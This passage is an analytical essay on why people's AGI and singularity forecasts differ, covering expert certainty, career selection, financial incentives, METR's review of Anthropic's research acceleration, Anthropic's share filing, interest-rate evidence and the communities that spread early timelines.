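Both theories are about how sure people are, but most arguments about the singularity are about how soon they expect it. A timeline shows both. Suppose Anna gives AGI a 10% chance by 2027, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2070, while Ben gives the same probabilities for 2055, 2060 and 2065. Anna's median date is thirty years earlier, but Ben is much surer of when AGI will arrive, since he puts 80% of his probability into ten years and she spreads the same amount over forty-three. A newspaper would probably still describe Anna as more confident because she expects AGI sooner.

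Müller and Bostrom asked for all three dates in their 2012 and 2013 polls, so the results allow a rough comparison of certainty. Among participants in AGI conferences, the median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance were 43 years apart. The gap was 46 years for the most-cited AI authors, 57 for philosophers and theorists, and 73 for Greek AI researchers. The AGI participants gave an earlier median date than the most-cited authors but were about equally unsure. The philosophers and theorists, who mostly did no technical work, were less sure than the most-cited authors, contrary to what one would expect from enchantment. The groups were small, and the gaps are between group medians rather than each person's own dates, so the comparison can rule out only a very strong effect of distance.

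### Where people in AI stand

The table gives a rough placement of the main groups in MacKenzie's scheme.

| People | What they mostly see | Nearest position |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who train models | Failed training runs, abandoned ideas, unreleased models | Makers |
| Executives and investors | Summaries, demonstrations, sales figures | Committed managers |
| Engineers who use AI tools daily | Good and bad output on their own work | Committed users |
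| Philosophers and forecasters | Papers, benchmarks, conversations with researchers | Outsiders, not necessarily alienated |
| The public | Consumer products and news | Outsiders, some of them alienated |

Several of these groups fit awkwardly into MacKenzie's scheme. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis were both researchers before they ran AI companies, so they can presumably read both the raw results and the summaries. Forecasters vary a great deal, and one who talks to model trainers every week may hear about plenty of failures. Collins uses the term "interactional expertise" for what people learn by being immersed in a field's conversation without doing its practical work. The public doesn't match the scheme's alienated group either, since many people have no commitment for or against AI.

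Surveys of engineers who use AI tools provide the best evidence on certainty, and these engineers are less certain than the users MacKenzie described. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey*, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. Experienced developers were especially wary, with 20% highly distrusting the output and fewer than 3% highly trusting it. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from Google's DORA research team, found that about 90% of technology professionals used AI at work, while 30% had little or no trust in the code it produced. These surveys measure certainty about present output. They don't measure how soon developers expect AGI, and a developer who rewrites half of what an AI system produces could still expect it by 2030. The surveys also predate the current models, so the percentages may well be different now.

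Developers probably have more doubts than missile managers did because developers find out when they are wrong. A faulty program may fail within minutes, and the person who accepted the code has to repair it. Missile managers never saw their weapons used in a nuclear war, where the accuracy figures would have mattered. If this is the reason, the certainty trough should appear mainly among people who rely on a technology but can't check it. An investor who has watched an impressive demonstration fits that description better than a programmer does.

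Technical specialists do not always pass on their doubts to people outside the laboratory. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in the United Kingdom, all directly involved in developing the technology, mostly about the years 2017 to 2019, when interest in AI was growing quickly. The specialists said that hype could harm their research, because people would expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funds. The people best able to report the problems therefore had a reason to play them down in the documents that funders read. This could produce MacKenzie's pattern even if nobody was careless, since a manager who believes a grant proposal will be more confident than the person who wrote it.

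Galanos also found that few AI specialists had taken part in the debates that shaped public opinion and government policy. Well-known people with no technical specialisation in AI had done more to present it as a solution to many problems or as the end of humanity. This is close to Collins's prediction that distant observers find a science either perfect or disastrous. The specialists, by contrast, could not agree on what AI is or whether anyone could define it.

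The interviews don't directly measure how certain people are about a singularity or how soon they expect it, because Galanos was studying promises, funding and definitions. They also come from one country and predate ChatGPT. Some of the boldest public forecasts now come from people who build AI systems.

### Early forecasts from inside the laboratories

Several researchers at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, give earlier dates for the singularity than most people do, so distance from technical work alone does not explain early dates. *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, a Chinese news article by 鲍, reports that Oriol Vinyals, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, both said at a conference in Berkeley at the start of August 2026 that recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027 or 2028.

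Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, said at the same conference that recursive self-improvement would probably come in the next few years, but that present technology was far from it. He said models could already help design parts of other models, which he compared to using steam engines to build the next generation of steam engines. In this one case, a manager was vaguer than the people building the technology, although the trough would lead one to expect him to be more certain.

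All three statements show how early a date the speaker expects, but a phrase such as "2027 or 2028" gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell how surprised the speaker would be by a date of 2035. Three people who agreed to speak at an AI conference are a poor sample of laboratory staff, and all of them have careers, and probably money, tied to the industry. Still, enchantment can't easily explain their dates, since they have seen many experiments fail.

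Insiders' confidence may instead come from private evidence. Outsiders don't see a laboratory's failures, but they also don't see its successes until the company releases them, so someone who sees only released models may be months behind. Outsiders also can't use models on the same scale. The forecaster Peter Wildeford guesses that AI companies run their own systems with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. Most of what only insiders knew in MacKenzie's case was unfavorable evidence about accuracy, but some of what only AI insiders know is evidence of greater capability, so being closer to the work could make a reasonable person expect AGI sooner.

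A sceptical outsider who is given access to insiders' data should move towards their early dates for a singularity if those dates reflect private evidence, but should remain unconvinced if the dates come from the insiders' loyalty or pay.

### METR's visit to Anthropic

Something close to this experiment took place between August and October 2026, when staff of METR, an outside evaluator, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment.

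The team's estimate that the pace has roughly doubled applies to well-specified tasks and is relative to March 2024 to October 2025. It is based partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

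The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, these outsiders moved closer to the insiders' view. The figures also show how private evidence could have changed their minds. Mowshowitz observed that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress, but the unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend.

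Eleven weeks is long enough for a visitor to pick up an institution's mood as well as its data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. But the team had questioned insiders' beliefs before. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small and the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research, including a trial of developers' productivity, had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

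Readers can't check everything METR saw on its visit, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A laboratory with no speed-up would also want to protect its methods, so the redactions are hardly evidence for or against a speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considered it significant that METR had found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the public has to take much of that finding on trust.

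Despite their access, METR's staff called their main estimate highly uncertain and said they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reported that Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain too. Both groups had unusually strong evidence of rapid progress but doubted what it meant, and in this doubt they resemble MacKenzie's makers.

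Anthropic's public risk report of August expressed less doubt than the private version that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two. The public report put the speed-up below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

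The same thing happened to METR's finding as it spread, but in the other direction. The researchers had written about probable progress on well-specified tasks. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and saw only the public version of the report. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from that version that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Mowshowitz, who was further from the project, wrote that this was "what has been obviously happening". The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the type of task.

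That sequence looks like Collins's enchantment, but it is only one case and has other explanations. A news summary has to be short. Mowshowitz listed ways the estimate could be wrong, and he had reached his view before the report came out, so his certainty did not come from reading a simplified version of it. Cotra was making a narrower judgement than METR, since she was comparing a published estimate with a published definition.

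Anthropic was slower than some outsiders to announce that it had met the threshold. In early November it said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said in an amended filing that it had done so, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. A company may have legal and commercial reasons to be careful about such an announcement, so its official caution is no better a guide to its researchers' beliefs than a chief executive's bold forecast.

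### A different answer from Google DeepMind

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

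Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave very different accounts, which would be surprising if working in a frontier laboratory were enough to make people believe in an intelligence explosion. The difference fits better with the explanation that beliefs depend on private evidence, since each company can see mainly its own results. But the two measurements are not equivalent, because outsiders examined Anthropic, while Google DeepMind assessed itself with its own index. The laboratories may also differ in how they use AI or in how fast they were improving before.

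Private evidence also does not fully explain Vinyals's early date. He expected recursive self-improvement in 2027 or 2028, but two months later his employer reported that its progress had not sped up, so his forecast was not based only on an acceleration that his laboratory had already measured. He may have been extrapolating from something other than the index, such as the growing share of work that AI can do, or he may disagree with the company's interpretation.

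In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article defines the term as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors, and links it to a faster launch schedule.

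His remark may not contradict the October report. AI that helps people is a much weaker condition than AI that does nearly all the research, and by this looser definition the steady progress reported in October already involved recursive self-improvement. Faster debugging could also allow more frequent releases without a faster rise in capability per year. If improvements are getting harder to find, a laboratory might need more and more help from AI just to keep its progress steady. AI would then be a major factor even though the index showed no acceleration. Google DeepMind's situation may also have changed in the intervening weeks, or its chief may have been more enthusiastic in an interview than the company was in a report. Evidently, people with access to much the same internal data can describe it very differently.

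### Neither a line nor a trough

Forecasts do not get steadily earlier or later with distance from technical work. Some of the earliest come from inside frontier laboratories, but futurists, who are often far from technical work, also give early dates. Published AI researchers, who build and test models, give much later dates on average. The forecasts of the four professions on the LEAP panel hardly differ. MacKenzie's certainty trough does not fit these dates well either, because it would predict unusual faith in AI among people one step away from the work, and people at several distances expect a singularity soon.

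It is harder to judge whether certainty in AI follows MacKenzie's trough. The doubts of METR's team and of Galanos's specialists fit the pattern's claim that people who produce technical knowledge are aware of its uncertainties. The treatment of the August report and METR's findings also shows how qualifications can disappear before results reach the public. There is much less evidence in AI for the middle of the trough, where people committed to a technology but not directly involved in producing the knowledge should have the fewest doubts. Developers who depend on AI tools are often doubtful, and executives' public statements are a poor measure of how sure they are. A fair test would ask researchers, managers and investors connected with the same company for the dates by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI, then compare the width of their ranges. MacKenzie's pattern would predict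 the narrowest ranges among the managers and investors who expect AGI soon.

"Distance" from technical work combines several things that can vary separately: whether a person sees failures, sees unreleased successes, can check claims, and wants the technology to succeed. A programmer outside the laboratories sees failures every day but no unreleased models. An investor may see a new model early and never see it fail. A philosopher with friends at Anthropic may hear about both failures and unreleased models. All three work outside the laboratories, but they have different reasons for confidence or doubt, and for expecting an early date.

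## Who enters the field, and what careers and investment reward

People partly choose how involved they get in AI. Someone who expects AGI within ten years has more reason to study machine learning, apply to a frontier laboratory or buy shares in AI companies than someone who expects it in 2100. Once people are in the field, their pay and reputation may depend on what others expect from AI. Either process could make forecasts of early AGI common in the field, even if those forecasts were no more accurate than anyone else's.

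### How a field can fill with believers

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI researchers probably expect human-level AI sooner, on average, than a random group of equally well-informed people would, because optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field. People's forecasts depend partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism and their understanding of the history of technology. Researchers who think human-level AI is near are also more likely to specialise in AGI, which makes the specialists more optimistic still.

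Suppose 10,000 graduates are choosing careers, and 20% of them expect AGI soon. If 5% of those 2,000 people and 0.5% of the other 8,000 enter AGI work, the field gains 100 people who expect AGI soon and 40 who don't. About 71% of the new entrants then expect AGI soon, although nobody has changed their mind.

The percentage of believers in the field depends on how much likelier they are than other people to enter it. The graduates included one believer for every four others. Believers were ten times as likely to enter, so the field has ten believers for every four others. If they had been only twice as likely, the field would have two for every four, or 33%. Of the 9,860 graduates who stayed out, 1,900 (19%) expect AGI soon, which is close to the 20% among all graduates. For the same reason, AI Impacts expects most of the bias to be in the small group that people chose to join rather than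 the large group they left.

This kind of selection skews polls that mostly question people inside the field. A pollster who interviewed 70 people from the field and 70 from outside would find that about 45% expected AGI soon, more than twice the true share. Eighty percent of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were of AI or AGI researchers. Newer surveys such as LEAP reduce the problem by reporting results for economists, superforecasters and the public separately.

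Expertise could produce the same gap. Suppose beliefs don't affect career choice, so only 28 of the 140 newcomers expect AGI soon when they start. Over the next few years, another 72 come to expect it because of their experience with AI systems. The field again has 100 believers out of 140, and a survey taken on a single day would give the same result in both cases. AI Impacts accepts that expertise is hard to rule out. It estimates that selection accounts for at most the gap between the groups, which is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. But if technical work makes people more doubtful, as MacKenzie's account of missile engineers suggests, it would offset part of the selection effect, which could then be larger than the gap.

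To separate selection from learning, researchers would have to ask students when they expect a singularity before they choose a career, then follow both those who enter AI and those who don't. If selection explains the difference between the groups, it should be there from the start and stay about the same, whereas if learning explains it, it should appear later. Applicants who narrowly missed a job or fellowship would be a particularly useful comparison, because they wanted to join the field but didn't get the experience. The study would also have to track people who leave, since the average view in the field will shift if doubters quit, even if nobody who stays changes their mind.

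Even then, newcomers might move towards earlier dates because they had learned something or because they had copied their colleagues. Their short-term predictions would help to show which, because someone who has learned how AI works should get better at predicting next year's results, while someone who has copied their colleagues would improve only if those colleagues were right.

Existing evidence only slightly supports selection. Grace and colleagues found no significant relation between researchers' years in the field and their dates for HLMI. If experience steadily moved people towards earlier dates, one would expect such a relation. But their groups were small, and people may learn most of what matters in their first year. Selection may also favour people with good judgement. Someone who joined a laboratory in 2015 because they expected larger neural networks to work very well was selected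 for an optimistic belief that turned out to be right.

### Which forecasts pay

Incentives can affect what people say without affecting what they believe. A founder might privately expect AGI in 2035 but tell investors 2029. Even if no one exaggerates, funders can also end up selecting a group with unusually early forecasts, for example by hearing from fifty founders and giving money to the five with the earliest dates.

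The table gives the forecasts that would help or hurt each group, judging by how its members earn their money.

| Group | Forecasts that help | Forecasts that hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Very capable AI is near, and their company can build it | AGI is distant, or a rival will get there first |
| Employees with shares | Their company's sales will keep growing quickly | Customers will be slow to adopt AI, or governments will restrict it |
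| Venture capitalists | A few AI companies may become enormously valuable | AI will bring steady, modest profits |
| Grant-funded academics | Important results are possible within the life of a grant | The problem is hopeless, or a company will soon solve it |
| Safety organisations | The danger is near and serious, but work can still prevent it | The danger is remote, or nobody can do anything about it |

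Venture capitalists usually have to return their investors' money in about ten years, so a founder who promises AGI in 2060 has little to offer them. But investing in a company doesn't show that they expect its promise to come true. If a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies, and each has a 5% chance of returning a hundred times the money, then on average one succeeds and brings in $1 billion, five times what the fund spent. The fund's managers could therefore make all 20 investments while believing that each company would probably fail.

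Employees can have a lot of money at stake. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at $183 billion in December 2025. By the middle of 2026, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, was analysing a valuation of $965 billion, which would make an early employee's shares worth about five times as much, before any dilution from new shares. PitchBook calculated that this valuation requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Rijo (2026) reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so annual revenue would have to grow to between five and seven times that pace. This gives shareholders a strong reason to predict rapid growth, but a company could sell that much useful software without a singularity.

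The incentives of academics and safety organisations are more mixed. The British AI specialists whom Galanos interviewed admitted that they often exaggerated slightly to secure funds. But an academic who told a funder that AGI would arrive in two years would give it a reason to refuse a five-year grant. A safety organisation needs donors to think the danger is close enough to deserve money now, but if it gives a very early date, donors may decide that it is too late to help. They may also stop listening if the date passes without a disaster. People who doubt that a singularity is near also have careers and reputations to protect.

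On the LEAP panel, people in the AI industry and economists differed very little in how fast they expected AI to progress. Since presumably few economists own large stakes in AI companies, this is evidence against financial interest having a strong effect on forecasts across the industry. However, few of the panel's members worked at leading AI companies, where people have the most to gain financially. Todd's comparison of forecasts with results is more consistent with some bias among company leaders, who were the ones who overestimated recent progress, though only slightly.

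### Promises that nobody can check yet

Ordinary hype tends to fade when people can try the product. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) describes a longer-lasting kind that he calls "deep hype". Its promises to transform civilisation reach so far into an undefined future that almost nobody can verify them now.

In his account, a company promises something enormous but leaves its definition, uses and date open, so nobody can show that the promise has failed. Investors and governments fear missing out, and their money pays for better models. The visible progress of ordinary AI then makes the larger promise more believable, which attracts more money. He contrasts AGI with narrowly defined technologies such as insulin. Their developers find it harder to recover from a failure because everyone knows what the product was meant to do.

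Belsunces Gonçalves finds nine areas of uncertainty in statements about AGI, including what it is, what it would be used for and how it would make money. One of his examples about timing is Altman's remark in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is early 2030, and five thousand is the middle of 2038. He also reports that OpenAI and Microsoft set a benchmark for AGI of at least $100 billion in profits, which a company could reach without AI that matches people at most cognitive work.

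He calls vivid ideas of this kind "sociotechnical fictions", imagined things that people treat as nearly real because scientists and engineers describe them. He argues that venture capitalists benefit from the uncertainty and encourage founders to overpromise.

This is a theoretical reading of statements by AGI's promoters that Belsunces Gonçalves selected. He did not measure whether vague promises raise more money than precise ones, which would require comparing many companies' claims and funding. He also treats AGI as technically infeasible, although much of the disagreement between believers and doubters is about whether it is feasible. Because he includes hopes and fears, and early and distant dates, in the same deep hype, it is hard to think of a statement about AGI that would be evidence against his account.

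His account fits near-term forecasts less well than distant ones. He suggests that changing timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies, but he also cites Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who in 2011 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Although Legg already had a company to promote, he chose a date that people could check within his career. A speaker who wanted to make a promise too distant to check would not choose 2028, or Amodei's "2026 or 2027". However, "AGI" is vague enough that a forecaster whose date has passed can argue that existing systems already qualify.

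Customers have also begun to supply some of the money that once came only from investors. Fortune reported that Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026. Those customers were buying tools they could test the same day, so deep hype can't explain their spending, though it may explain part of how highly investors value the company.

### An expectation in a prospectus

A company has to choose its words more carefully in a securities filing than on a podcast, because investors can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees. The same filing included the company's announcement that, judging by expected progress, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated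 research.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the relevant passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had previously failed to notice one in time. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold. In a document dated 9 November, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two judgements can both be correct, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

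The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubled pace of progress. Including expectations is sensible because benchmark scores show faster progress only after a company has done the research and trained the models. A company that waited for those scores would take its precautions late. But outsiders can do little to check an expectation. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions had prevented METR from publishing forecasts of future models' performance.

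Anthropic had several possible reasons to make the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October version as a business plan based on achieving recursive self-improvement, without which the company would lose to its rivals. Investors who accept that plan would probably take the threshold as good news. The company's lawyers would want to disclose a known risk so that shareholders could not complain later. Anthropic may also simply have applied its safety policy. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, which is a little surprising if the purpose was publicity.

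To address the problem of financial incentives, Anthropic generally has trustees with no financial interest in the company choose a majority of its board. The founders will still control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's filing.

### Warnings and sacrifices

Money could help explain why so many more people now hear about the singularity, and why they hear about it so often from executives. It can't explain where the expectation came from, because Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965 and Vinge predicted the singularity in 1993, long before investors were paying hundreds of billions of dollars for AI companies.

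Many of those executives also warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that such warnings are effective marketing, because they imply that the company's technology is extremely powerful and present its leaders as reluctant guardians who need large amounts of capital, little regulation and control over the important decisions. He argues that they also draw attention away from present harms, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers.

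A share offering is a good place to look for this sales pitch. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares for IPO* (2026) drew attention to the company's statement that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity". But Mowshowitz, who read the same October filing closely, found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company. If warnings of extinction helped to sell shares, Anthropic would have had good reason to emphasize them. The warnings might still help to influence politicians or attract staff, which is closer to what O'Sullivan has in mind.

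His argument also applies only to people who are building AI, so it doesn't explain why most of the AI Futures Project's volunteers took the risk of a catastrophe seriously.

Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than statements, provided that someone without the belief would have been unlikely to make them. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take the shares away. Kokotajlo went on to found the AI Futures Project, and the episode helped to make him well known, but he could hardly have counted on that when he refused. His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said about the dangers of AI, though it does not support the dates he predicts.

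Most career decisions are harder to interpret. A researcher who leaves a university for a frontier laboratory may double her salary, so the move reveals little about how soon she expects a singularity. Company spending is ambiguous too. Rijo reports that Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Its managers must expect sales to grow enormously. But they may also be spending because they fear that a rival will, and if they are wrong about sales, much of the loss would fall on shareholders and lenders.

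### What interest rates suggest about belief

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. "EMH" stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, put the essay on its website, even though the argument undermines the early forecasts that supposedly benefit safety organisations.

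The reasoning starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be very rich in ten years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract loans. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate and g is the economy's growth rate. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they will not be alive to enjoy it. σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to consumption that varies from year to year. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%. Extinction risk raises ρ, so a 1% chance of extinction each year would add about one percentage point to the interest rate.

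Actual rates were far lower. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly wrong. If the markets were wrong, believers could borrow cheaply or make money by betting that rates would rise.

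Some evidence suggests that people save according to how long they expect to live. Chow and colleagues cite studies from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these are risks to individuals, and no market has a record of pricing human extinction correctly.

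Three years later, the 30-year real rate had risen to 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range, Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March. He contrasted this with people in San Francisco, who were staking their careers and tens of billions of dollars on a new industrial revolution. He did not think markets ruled out a boom like that of the late 1990s, and he thought a much greater acceleration was possible in the long run. AI companies' borrowing for data centres has probably also pushed rates up, so the recent rise isn't clear evidence that investors expect explosive growth.

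Critics have mostly questioned whether expectations of AI would raise rates at all. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth can bring new and better goods, not just more of the existing ones. If a dollar will buy something valuable in 2040 that nobody can buy today, people may want to save more, which would lower rates. A person who fears extinction might also keep saving, because savings matter only in the futures where people survive.

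Another objection is that AI may enrich only a few people, leaving everyone else with good reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that the rich have the most influence on asset prices, and that the economy could hardly grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that compete for a share of future AI wealth. These households accept lower returns on productive investment because being rich when AI arrives has a value of its own, but interest rates still rise.

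In the latest version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi examined how yields on American government bonds moved around 30 release dates for new AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas on the simple theory an impressive model should raise rates.

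They then split the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast for AGI had moved earlier or later at the time. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner, and did not change significantly around the other 13. The pattern held when they removed any one release and when they made comparisons with other dates that move markets, such as central-bank meetings, but it was weaker over longer periods.

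Bond investors therefore seem to react to news about AI, but the data can't show which of several explanations for the fall in yields is right. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi considered, investors became slightly more pessimistic about growth, or thought that extreme outcomes such as extinction or unlimited abundance were less likely. In other models, yields can fall even though investors expect faster growth. For example, good news about AI may enrich people who already save a lot, or it may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

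Even if Chow and colleagues are right about the direction, interest rates can rule out only fairly strong expectations. With their values for ρ and σ, if investors were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 30% halfway through the life of a ten-year bond, the bond would have to pay about 16% a year after inflation. If they gave the jump a 50% chance, the figure would be 7.6%, because an extra dollar is worth less to people who have become rich, so investors give more weight to the future without the jump. At 20% it would be 4.6%, and at 5% it would be 3.4%, compared with 3% if nobody expected a jump. Halperin estimates that long-term rates have risen by about three percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, so a 5% chance of explosive growth could easily go unnoticed.

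## How beliefs spread within communities

Most people who estimate when a singularity might happen read other people's forecasts, discuss them with friends and colleagues, and settle on a date close to those of people they trust. This is usually sensible, because nobody has time to check everything. But it can make one person's judgement look like the independent judgement of hundreds, and many of the earliest forecasts come from people who read the same websites and know one another.

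### The communities and their institutions

Early timelines are common in five communities with overlapping memberships.

| Community | Shared aim | Where members meet |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanists | Overcoming ageing and other biological limits with technology | Mailing lists in the 1990s, later conferences |
| Rationalists | Reasoning better, especially about probabilities | The forum LessWrong, the blog Astral Codex Ten, shared houses in Berkeley |
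| Effective altruists | Doing as much good as possible with limited money and time | The Effective Altruism Forum, university groups, 80,000 Hours |
| AI safety researchers | Preventing harm from advanced AI | Research fellowships, nonprofits, safety teams at companies |
| San Francisco laboratory staff | Building advanced AI | OpenAI, Anthropic and the social circles around them |

The writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has belonged to several communities where belief in a near-term singularity has spread. In the 1990s he wrote on transhumanist mailing lists, and in 2000 he co-founded an institute to build a friendly superintelligence. He later came to think that such a machine would probably kill everyone, and in 2009 he started LessWrong. His institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a conference through which Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of the first investors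 in DeepMind.

Effective altruism began among philosophers in Oxford who wanted to know which charities help people most. Many of its members turned to AI because they judge causes by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving eight billion lives is worth as much as saving eight million for certain. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of the movement and has funded much of the research, training and forecasting in AI safety.

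Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) that these circles have merged into an "AI safety epistemic community", a network whose members share moral aims and ideas about what counts as knowledge. Their qualitative study looks at web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In each, the community produces knowledge and recruits people at the same time. For example, a forum post can make an argument about timelines and also get its author noticed by employers. Members then take the community's ideas into jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations.

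The history of the AI Futures Project follows this route closely. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published a forecast on LessWrong called *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him a year later, and after leaving he founded the project to write a sequel, *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write it. The project built the sequel's website with Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, and the site directs readers who want to get involved to fellowships at MATS, Horizon and RAND.

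Some people who comment on forecasts also influence funding. In *AI #196*, an issue of his newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026) gave thanks that he had become "trusted to distribute remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in. A reader who hopes for a grant has some reason to care what he thinks about timelines, although that does not mean he rewards people for agreeing with him.

Social ties within a community could help a belief spread, but their existence doesn't prove that they changed anyone's mind. People who already expected AGI soon had more reason to join. Climate scientists also share conferences, journals and funders, and few people would dismiss their forecasts for that reason. Shared institutions weaken a group's evidence only if they lead members to repeat conclusions they haven't checked or keep their doubts to themselves.

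### How copying hides evidence

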